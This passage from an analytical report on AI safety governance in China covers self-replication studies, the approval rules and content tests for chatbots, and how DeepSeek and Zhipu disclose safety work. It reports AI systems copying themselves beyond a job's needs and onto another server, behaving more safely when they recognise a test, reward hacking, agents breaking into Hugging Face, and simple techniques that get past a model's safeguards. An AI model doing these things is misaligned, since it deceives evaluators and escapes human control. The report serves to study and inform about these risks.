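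Later work has made the Fudan result look more important. The same group tested 32 AI systems in 2025 and found that 11 could replicate, including one whose model was small enough to run on a personal computer. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), another Chinese study, addressed the problem of instructions by giving agents ordinary jobs, such as keeping an online service running under heavy demand, and counting how often they made more copies of themselves than the job needed. More than half of the 21 models showed a marked tendency to do so under pressure. In 2026 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, showed a Chinese open-weight model breaking into another server and setting up a copy of itself there, which is much closer to what people fear.

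Dai Jiarun, who co-wrote the first Fudan study, has since co-founded the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab at the university, which is developing ways for outsiders to evaluate models. He told the South China Morning Post that openness was not the fundamental source of risk. He gave more weight to what a model can do, what access it has and how much it costs to run, and pointed out that large open-weight models still need expensive computers. This is true of the largest models, but his group's finding about small ones suggests that cost will not be much of a barrier for long.

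The second study concerns whether safety tests can be trusted. During routine tests, a Fudan team noticed that a reasoning model sometimes recognised that it was being tested and then behaved more safely. *Evaluation Faking* (Fan and colleagues, 2025) examined many models for the same pattern. The team ran standard safety benchmarks and used a monitoring method to search each model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised a test and changed its answer as a result.

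In the first version of the paper, reasoning models recognised tests 16% more often than other models. In some cases, a model with 671 billion parameters faked over 30% more often than models with 32 billion, while small models hardly faked at all. Models given a basic memory of earlier exchanges were 2.3 times as likely to recognise a test and scored 19% higher on safety. If this holds generally, safety scores are least reliable for the most capable models.

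The main doubt is whether recognizing a test causes a model to behave more safely, since its written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what produced its answer. A model asked a crude question about making a bomb might mention that it looks like a test but refuse because it looks dangerous. "Faking" also suggests an intention to deceive, whereas the model may only have learned to take extra care with certain kinds of questions. Either way, a model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use will get a score that is too high. This applies to Shanghai AI Lab's zones and Concordia's risk monitor as much as to any American test.

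### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Senior Chinese scientists have made some of their strongest public statements about catastrophe jointly with foreigners. Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin, founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), started the International Dialogues on AI Safety in October 2023. More than 20 scientists and governance experts met for three days at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. According to Tsinghua AIR, the signatories warned that uncontrolled frontier AI could pose unacceptable risks to all of humanity. They asked leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and nonprofit safety research in at least the same proportion. Yao and Zhang thus endorsed public funding for nonprofit safety research, which Chinese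 researchers still do not have.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, was the first high-level closed-door forum on the subject in China, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). The meeting's statement set out red lines that no AI system should cross, the first of which was copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help. Nine months later, the Fudan group published its claim that models had crossed a red line.

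In Venice that September, the participants declared AI safety a global public good and said that scientists had not yet developed the means to control advanced AI and use it safely. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品",全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) reported this in Chinese on the university's website, so the same message was available to readers in China. At the fourth dialogue, held in July 2025 alongside the World AI Conference in Shanghai, participants called for red lines and for research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned there that self-improving AI could escape human control.

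By the fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, the emphasis had moved to misuse. The participants warned that within a year people with very little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) shows that the statement still included loss of control, but as one of the broader challenges ahead. The change probably reflects how quickly AI had improved at hacking. It may also help with governments, because Washington and Beijing can both see criminals with cyberweapons as a threat without agreeing about superintelligence.

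The organisers of the dialogues invite only a few dozen people, much of the discussion is private, and a joint statement doesn't record who argued for what. The dialogues also rely on the kind of organisation that China lacks. The Safe AI Forum, which specialises in this work, runs the series, and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting.

Some of the Chinese scientists speak just as plainly elsewhere. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, and Zeng Yi, president of the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance, joined two academics from North American universities for a discussion on Capitol Hill. Senator Bernie Sanders chaired it, and its title began "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence", according to Tsinghua I-AIIG (2026). Xue and Zeng run institutes, and Yao has a Turing Award,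 so they risk much less by speaking about catastrophe than a lecturer who still needs promotion.

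## The approval rules for chatbots and what they make safety staff work on

Safety staff at a Chinese AI company have less choice than professors about what to work on, because regulators must approve a chatbot before the public can use it. Many of the regulators' concerns are political, and addressing them may leave the company little time for work on catastrophic risk.

### How a chatbot gets approved

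In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI services. That July, it and six other regulators issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August. *China Publishes Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Mark, 2023) notes that the final text was more supportive of the technology than the draft. Article 2, as translated in Sidley's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers services that use generative AI to produce text, pictures, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China.

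A company first tests its own service and writes up the results in a security assessment. It then gives the provincial authorities access, often just by sending them an API key, and they run their own tests. If the service passes, the CAC carries out a national review. Labenz, who described the process on Cognitive Revolution, says the company can launch once the CAC approves, and a public online register lists the approved services. A company that fails has to fix the problems before it can launch.

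All the big companies have services on the register, but not every new model gets its own entry. Small improvements seem to need only a lighter check, and Labenz could not find out how regulators decide which improvements count as small. Much probably depends on informal contact. He gathered from companies that they were in touch with the government at least weekly, and that some staff might be in touch daily.

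For about six months in 2023, the government kept a number of companies from launching chatbots while officials worked out standards and a process for approving them. Baidu, for example, presented its Ernie Bot in March but did not open it to everyone until the end of August. The government was evidently willing to hold back the country's AI industry, although officials were probably more worried about what chatbots would say than about whether people could control them.

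Long delays now seem rare. Labenz got the impression that officials want the companies to succeed, and companies can sometimes change officials' minds. When a draft rule required AI output to be accurate, companies explained that they could not guarantee this, and the regulators relaxed the rule. The companies he met seemed to accept the CAC's authority, though they might not have told a foreign podcaster if they resented it.

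### What the tests ask

The detailed requirements come from a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would be unlikely to pass the review. According to the China Media Project, the company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering every language and type of content its service offers, and update them at least once a month. The company must also guard against 31 listed risks and filter its training data.

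The standard grew out of a technical document that TC260, the official standards body, issued in February 2024. That document sorts the 31 risks into five groups and recommends a minimum number of questions for each risk:

| Group | Number of risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
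| Commercial misconduct | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Unreliable output in sensitive uses, such as medical advice | 2 | 20 | 40 |

Most of the political content is in the first group, which makes up about a quarter of the risks and at least a fifth of a 2,000-question test. The required minimums for all the risks add up to only 1,130 questions, so a nervous company could devote more than half of its test to this group. The group includes subversion and separatism, but also violence and pornography. Companies may have to interpret it broadly, judging by sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard. The China Media Project found advocacy of human rights listed in them as a possible threat to state power, and negative foreign opinion of China as a possible risk to national security.

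Under the 2024 document, a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions in one set of 500 or more, but no more than 5% of those in another set, which covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture. It therefore cannot pass by refusing every question about China. Staff have to teach it some fine political distinctions, and may have to revise them when the news changes.

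In the talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI (2024) explains that the same document advised companies to pay attention to catastrophic risks from models that deceive people, copy or modify themselves, or help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But it set no concrete tests for these risks. The first draft of the national standard, in May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks, and the final version kept to current harms, as Concordia AI observed. A company could therefore fail the review because of its chatbot's answers about Taiwan, but not for not testing whether the model would resist being shut down.

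### How approval could crowd out other safety work

Suppose one of a company's ten safety staff wants to spend three months testing whether its next model hides mistakes from users. That person could instead be updating the question bank, which is due every month. If the company neglects the question bank, its product may not launch, whereas neglecting the research will probably cause no harm this year. The government has also shown that it can damage an industry quickly, as when it suddenly banned much of the country's private tutoring. A sensible manager would put the question bank first, even if they worried about losing control of AI.

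It is hard to tell how often managers make this choice, because the big Chinese companies do not appear to publish how many safety staff they have or how those staff divide their time. One clue is ByteDance's advertisement for a *Model Safety Analyst* to follow developments in AI safety, design tests of its models and analyse the results. ByteDance accepted degrees in journalism, law, international relations and regional studies as well as computer science, and warned that the work might involve harmful or sensitive content. This sounds more like judging delicate answers than studying a model's inner workings, but American companies also hire policy specialists for safety work. According to AI Safety in China, Alibaba covered alignment, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and content screening in a single report in 2025, which suggests that it sees them as parts of one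 job.

ByteDance reorganised this work twice in 2026. In August it reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who had overseen platform responsibility and livestreaming. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), the department mostly supplies data for the company's models, which includes finding, generating and cleaning it. Counting the department as safety staff would greatly exaggerate ByteDance's safety effort.

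The second department, Model-Alignment & Preparedness, is much closer to what American companies mean by a safety team. ByteDance's AI lab Seed announced it in October, and its leader, Yan Lin, reports to the head of Seed. According to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), it will write specifications for how models should behave, train and test models, and try to keep agents within the limits people have authorised. It will also work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seed was hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, and promised them computing capacity comparable to that of its frontier model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026).

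Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that the Chinese newspaper The Paper called this the first such department at a frontier AI lab in China. If so, other leading Chinese labs still had no separate department for this work in late 2026, which fits the crowding-out argument. The new department's first members came from ByteDance's Responsible AI and Chat teams, so some of them had probably been doing alignment research alongside more routine work. But ByteDance also showed that a company under the CAC's rules can assign staff and computers specifically to catastrophic risk. Seed gave a commercial reason, saying that safety and alignment would determine whether companies could deploy models at scale.

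### From content to agents

By the time Labenz visited in July 2026, companies felt they had content control "pretty well figured out". They rely partly on a separate monitor that checks what the model writes. In several Chinese apps, he saw a chatbot start to answer a sensitive question, then delete the answer and refuse. A company can probably reuse much of this monitor for its next model, so content control should need less new work than it did in 2023.

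People at the companies mostly wanted to talk to their American visitor about agents and whether anyone could control them. At one large technology company, senior managers, including the head of AI security, insisted that they cared about catastrophic risks, including biological and chemical weapons. Managers have an obvious reason to tell a visiting American this. They also have a business reason to worry about agents, since an agent that deletes a customer's files or spends the customer's money will cost the company sales.

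The standards bodies have moved in the same direction. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab. According to Concordia AI, which has since joined the group, Zhou called at its first meeting for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". TC260 then published a 90-page report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards. Most of the threats are near-term, such as leaked data and unauthorised tool use, but AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* notes that the report also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

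The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark in February 2026. A year earlier it had been narrowing its work, and the results it published in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and it is unclear when CAICT will test for the rest.

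If regulators made such tests compulsory, the approval system could start to encourage work on catastrophic risk. Ng pointed out in 2024 that the CAC could add biological weapons to the assessment companies already have to complete. If a model had to pass a test for deception before launch, its developer would soon hire people who knew how to run one. A draft cybercrime law from January 2026 is a small step in this direction, since it would require AI companies to watch for and report users who generate malicious code in bulk.

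But the older kind of work is growing too. Since July 2026, companies that offer AI companions have had to provide separate modes for children of different ages, get parents' consent for users under 14 and keep virtual partners away from minors. Crowding out was probably a serious problem in 2023 and 2024, when companies were still learning to pass the review, and a smaller one by late 2026. The approval system's effect on companies' initiative may last longer. Labenz suspects that companies have come to see safety standards as the government's job, and that a company publishing its own might seem to be overstepping.

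### Rules for services, not models

The interim measures apply only to companies that offer a service to the public, as law.co.il's *China Begins Regulating Generative AI Services* explains. A company that only publishes a model's weights for others to download therefore does not need approval under the measures, but another Chinese company that builds a chatbot on that model does.

Several people gave Labenz a reasonable defence of this approach. The largest open-weight models have trillions of parameters, too many to run on a laptop, so most people will use them through a company's service. Regulators can inspect that service, including any monitor the company has added. Officials also believe they could withdraw a dangerous model inside China by ordering cloud companies to stop running it. Labenz thinks they could even find a sizeable secret operator from its electricity use.

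None of this protects people in other countries, and most of their governments could not remove a model from the internet. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* argues that no lab can enforce safeguards on GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model, once people have downloaded the weights. A criminal group can rent the hardware and run the model without the monitor. But some of the political training remains in the weights. When the China Media Project used an outside provider to ask a DeepSeek model about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model named none and praised the government's efforts to preserve Uyghur culture.

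The measures also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were working in a supposedly secure internal environment, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). A Chinese company would not have needed the CAC's approval to run a similar experiment. A separate rule from April 2026 fills a little of this gap by requiring companies, universities and research institutes to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they go ahead.

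Beijing could extend the rules to open-weight models but has had reasons not to. Free models spread Chinese technology abroad and win goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, also see no urgent need for regulation, but warn that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. They want a permanent centre to assess open models by how capable they are and how widely they could spread. The government may be considering a similar approach, since Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that it may introduce "tiered governance".

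### What American and British rules reward

Companies in the United States and Britain can launch a chatbot without a regulator's approval. An American company may be sued if its chatbot harms someone, but no official checks the chatbot's political answers before launch. The constitutional protection of free speech would make such a check very hard to impose. In 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating what frontier models can do. It decided not to publish the framework, as Hiscott and colleagues report, so outsiders cannot tell what work it encourages.

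California has gone further than the federal government. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law explicitly includes the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, and it covers models used only inside the company. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which would worry a large AI company much less than losing permission to operate.

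Britain has no general law on AI, and companies voluntarily let its AI Security Institute test their models. The Online Safety Act covers some chatbots, mainly to protect users from illegal material and children from harmful material, and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. So British law also gives companies a stronger reason to control content than to prevent a catastrophe, although it does not require them to protect the ruling party.

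OpenAI and Anthropic had people working on catastrophic risk years before California required anything, mainly because their founders and staff thought it mattered. Other American companies were just as free from approval rules but have done much less work on it. Labenz thinks that without OpenAI and Anthropic, most of the reported gap in safeguards between American and Chinese companies would disappear. Abolishing the CAC's review would probably free some Chinese safety staff for other work, but their managers would still have to want them to work on catastrophic risk.

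## DeepSeek and Zhipu: what companies test, promise and publish

DeepSeek and Zhipu are two of China's leading AI start-ups. Both publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, and neither needs a regulator's approval to do it. Their chatbots must pass the content review, but the companies mostly decide for themselves whether to test for catastrophic risk. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, has told the public more than DeepSeek. Neither appears to have published a frontier safety framework, which would state which abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do if a model develops them.

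### DeepSeek's missing test results

When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said the model came close to the best American ones. The system card, the document describing a model and its testing, did not mention any pre-release safety tests. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim wrote that skipping such tests would be "extremely irresponsible". Hashim thought V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but worried that a later model would be, and that nobody would find out until people had already downloaded it.

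Hashim acknowledged that DeepSeek might have tested the model without publishing the results. The company reportedly does test for frontier risks in private, but nobody outside it seems to have confirmed this. Private tests are still useful if managers act on the results. But when a company publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it tested for dangers and found none or didn't test at all.

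Outsiders have found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. According to *Red Lines*, an American think tank's report on seven Chinese developers, agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on American models. DeepSeek could have found a difference that large with fairly ordinary tests.

DeepSeek's disclosures since then seem narrow. In October 2026 Concordia AI covered the company's methods for limiting "reward hacking" by agents, in which a model exploits a loophole to earn a reward in training without doing the task properly. Reward hacking is relevant to loss of control because it is behavior the model's developers did not want. But there is little sign that DeepSeek published tests for weapons or cyberattacks with V4, its main model of 2026. In July 2026 it was the only Chinese company to get a failing grade in the Future of Life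 Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

By August, V4 was very good at finding security flaws. In Zhipu's published comparison, an August version of V4 scored 83.3% on CyberGym, a test of that skill, and Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. DeepSeek does not appear to have announced a similar delay for V4.

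### Zhipu's promise in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Each company promised to decide what level of risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish all this in a framework before the next summit, in February 2025.

Two more Chinese companies signed later. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that none of the three had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025. In August 2026, Nathan Labenz said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast that the Chinese frameworks were still missing. Zhipu was 18 months late by then.

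Zhipu has published a different kind of document, a share prospectus. Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, both went public around the start of 2026 and had to describe their businesses to investors. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #25* welcomed these disclosures as a new way to see how Chinese developers talk about safety. A prospectus has some credibility because a company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors. But its purpose is to tell investors about risks to the company, whereas a safety framework has to explain how the company could harm other people and when it would stop.

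### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

Zhipu came closest to acting as if it had a framework when it launched GLM-5.3 through its own service on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. The model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted more time to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could work with the model in controlled environments. A Concordia researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

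The skill was not entirely an accident. Zhipu had deliberately trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in simulated environments. But *GLM-5.3*, the company's model card, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". The biggest gains were in exploiting flaws, which means turning a weakness into a working attack. The card gives these scores:

| Model | Developer | Finding flaws (CyberGym) | Exploiting flaws (ExploitBench) |
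|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.6% | 76.5% |

The card openly reports GLM-5.3's abilities, including how well it attacks software, but contains no results from safety tests. It doesn't report how often the model refuses to attack software for a criminal, whether the model deceives its users, or whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

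Zhipu said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public. The weights went up on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), a German article, puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

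*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in this result. As Labenz understands it, Anthropic usually tests Chinese models without the monitoring their developers add, which would make this an unfair comparison of the two companies' services, though it is still the right way to test a model that anyone can download. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, published its own assessment of the model's hacking abilities that month and called them the strongest of any open-weight model.

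There is a reasonable case for releasing the model anyway, because defenders can then run it themselves without having to persuade its developer that they are defenders. Zhipu says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Axios reports that when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the guardrails on American models blocked its staff's requests for help, so they used GLM-5.2 instead.

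None of this explains why two weeks was enough. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have set no date for lifting the restriction, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Zhipu released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while still holding back those of the larger one. It seems to have decided as it went along. If it had published a framework, outsiders would have known in advance which test results would delay a release and which would make the company withhold the weights permanently.

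But it may have set a precedent. In late October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot's model, Kimi, was also being restricted from use in cyberattacks.

### The pledges of 2024 and 2025

Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, signed the AI Industry Alliance's AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The Alliance is a Chinese industry body that works closely with CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. The companies promised to put resources into safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and do research on frontier safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* called this the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had taken on AI safety, but noted that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining critical levels of risk.

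CAICT presented an expanded version in July 2025, under the name of CnAISDA, the state-backed safety network. The Chinese technology site IThome published the full text in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025). Some of it is fairly specific. Companies should name someone responsible for safety, and should have a team attack each model to find its weaknesses before they release or update it. Other parts leave plenty of room:

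- Tests of large models should concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on uses such as education, medicine, finance and law. The text does not mention biological weapons or loss of control.
- Companies should work to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios", but the text sets no level of risk at which they should stop.
- Companies should tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and possible risks, and can do this in a service agreement. They do not have to publish test results.

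If DeepSeek tested V3.2 privately, it could therefore have left the results out of the system card without clearly breaking the pledge. A company that signed the Seoul commitments would find it harder to justify not publishing a framework, because that was the central promise.

Chinese companies evidently don't mind signing safety pledges. It is harder to find out what they do afterwards.

CAICT does check to some extent. It asked the first signatories to send it details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. In July it said it would follow up through disclosures and tests. It also assessed 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. But ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has found high risks in some Chinese models and anonymised most of the results it reports. CAICT may tell a company about a bad result, but the company's customers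 usually won't find out. There is also no binding way to enforce the pledges.

It can be hard to tell even which companies signed. Elmgren and colleagues thought it significant that DeepSeek was missing from the second round of commitments. A commenter on their article replied that companies had not yet signed the second round because it was only a plan for future work, and that DeepSeek and others had disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying out the first. IThome's report partly supports the commenter, since it says that members of the network launched the text and names no companies that signed it. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it was backing out.

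### Concordia's review of ten companies

For its July 2026 report on the field, Concordia examined what ten major Chinese AI companies disclose about safety. According to Labenz on Cognitive Revolution, five of the ten had recently published a safety evaluation along with a new model, though not necessarily with every model.

This sounds much better than China Economic Review's count, in which fewer than 4% of releases came with safety results, but both can be true. A company that publishes one good evaluation and then releases 50 models without any would do well in Concordia's review and very badly in the other count. Many of the releases in that count were probably small or specialised versions that nobody would expect to be dangerous. The fairest measure would be the share of each company's most capable models that came with safety results, which neither figure shows.

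Labenz does not name the five companies that published, but his impression is that large, established firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and Ant do more safety work than start-ups. He suggests that they may have profitable businesses to protect, be more afraid of angering the government, be able to afford the staff, or have had longer to develop careful habits. Ant, for example, moves people's money, so it would have checked new software thoroughly long before it used AI agents. Labenz says he could not determine which explanation was right.

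Some other evidence fits, such as ByteDance's new department for alignment and catastrophic risk. But Alibaba, like DeepSeek, did not answer the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, and Zhipu, a start-up, signed the Seoul commitments first and delayed a model over its hacking skills. Size may also matter more for routine safety work than for catastrophic risk. A payments company has strong commercial reasons to stop an agent from emptying a customer's account, but those reasons do not apply to stopping a stranger from using its open-weight model to design a pathogen.

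In the United States, a company's size is a poor predictor of its work on catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups when they began theirs, while Meta has vast resources and a weaker record. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 *AI Safety Index* put Meta in the lower tier with xAI, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

### Why start-ups publish so little

**Catching up.** Most Chinese start-ups are trying to reach a level that American companies have already reached. Labenz thinks some of them conclude that they can follow without worrying much, because if models at that level were going to cause a disaster, they would have done so when OpenAI or Anthropic released them. He compares this to Meta's reasoning when it released its Llama models about a year behind the leaders, and he thinks Meta has been right so far.

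The argument was stronger when Meta was the leading open-weight developer. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were only about four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. That leaves less time for problems to appear in closed models before open ones catch up. American companies have also stopped giving everyone their most dangerous models. Anthropic let only trusted defenders use Claude Mythos Preview when it announced the model in April 2026. GLM-5.3 followed that summer with some of the same abilities, before anyone had seen what would happen if any criminal could use them. Even a closed model that has been public for a year is a poor guide to the risks of an open one if its developer monitored users and banned some of them throughout.

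The start-ups can point to evidence that Chinese models may lag further behind in dangerous skills than in general ability. When the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it did not manage the most serious kind of attack, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the best closed models, with their safeguards off, managed it in 20 on average. But GLM-5.3 scored far higher than K3 on the same benchmark a month later, so a company can't safely assume that the lag will last until its next release.

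DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions that month because so many people wanted to use Kimi K3. When chips are this scarce, safety testing takes them away from training models and serving customers. Testing agents uses especially large amounts of computing time, since a single task can take hours.

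The chip shortage explains missing tests better than missing publications, because posting results takes almost no computing power. Zhipu also had enough computing power for tests that help it sell GLM-5.3. It ran the model on 1,507 CyberGym tasks, and ran it and two competitors' models on another 869 tasks in a second hacking test. It apparently published no results on whether GLM-5.3 deceives people.

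**Price competition.** GLM-5.3 costs an average of $0.68 per task on a standard set, compared with $0.84 for Kimi K3 and $2.34 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Companies that compete on price have less to spend on researchers whose work brings in no revenue. Publishing a model's weights adds to the pressure to cut spending, because another company could host the same model and save money by leaving out the monitoring. Zhipu may have some protection, since GLM-5.3 has a more restrictive licence than the very permissive one it used for GLM-5.2.

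**Reactions to Zhipu's openness.** Zhipu's openness about GLM-5.3 drew a lot of criticism. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to Zhipu's announcement in a warning that open-weight models of this kind would help attackers. CAISI and Anthropic published their assessments in September, and American officials were already considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies for other reasons. Some of this would have happened even if Zhipu had said less, because outsiders can test any open-weight model. But a competitor's managers could easily conclude that DeepSeek's silence was safer.

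### Indifference or deference

On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz suggests that the frameworks are missing because Chinese companies see standards as the government's job and fear overstepping, rather than because they don't care about catastrophic risk.

Several facts fit Labenz's explanation. Seventeen companies signed the pledge that a Chinese state think tank promoted, but only three signed the Seoul pledge. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from a state-backed lab working with Concordia, not from a company. And if the reader who defended DeepSeek is right, companies explain their safety work when CAICT asks them.

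But CAICT has encouraged companies to do much of what would supposedly be overstepping. Concordia AI reports that when CAICT followed up on the 2024 pledge, it cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, two of the best-known American frameworks, and encouraged the signatories to share their own methods for evaluating risk. It's hard to see why a company would fear offending the government by following this advice. Zhipu also signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so unless it didn't mean to keep them, it can't have thought then that a framework was improper.

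Complete indifference doesn't fit the evidence any better. An indifferent company would not have delayed its best model for two weeks and publicly called it dangerous, although the announcement was also good advertising. ByteDance would not have set up its new department if it saw no value in the work.

The most likely explanation is that many of these companies care somewhat about catastrophic risk, and nobody makes them do more. The government has not yet set firm limits for such risk, so a company that leaves standards to the government has nothing to comply with. A company that adopted a written framework could have to hold back a model just as a competitor released one. If this explanation is right, few Chinese companies will publish frameworks unless the CAC makes doing so a condition of approval, and most would publish them soon after it did.

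### American companies and their promises

Chinese companies' record looks less unusual when compared with that of American companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Labenz generously counts 10 to 12 companies near the frontier in each country, so the two leaders are far from typical. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, the Berkeley research nonprofit, found that Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were much easier to trick into giving harmful answers than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and that Chinese models were easier still.

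In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The highest grade in the previous edition was only a C+, which went to Anthropic.

American companies have also gone back on promises. Elmgren and colleagues describe compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy around the world. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain firm rules of the form "if a model can do this, we will do that". The company later dropped the strictest of them, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called what remained a "trust us" regime.

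Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, weakened its own framework, which makes it harder to hold up American frameworks as a model for China. But Anthropic had published both versions, so Mowshowitz could compare them and criticize the changes. Nobody can do the same with Zhipu, because it has never published a framework.

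## What researchers in Chinese labs say about long-term risk

A company's published safety frameworks and test results don't show what its staff think. In late April and early May 2026, a group of American, British and Chinese writers and researchers spent nine days talking to people at most of China's leading AI labs. The visitors broadly agreed that few of these people had much to say about the long-term dangers of AI, but gave different reasons for it.

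### Nine days in the labs

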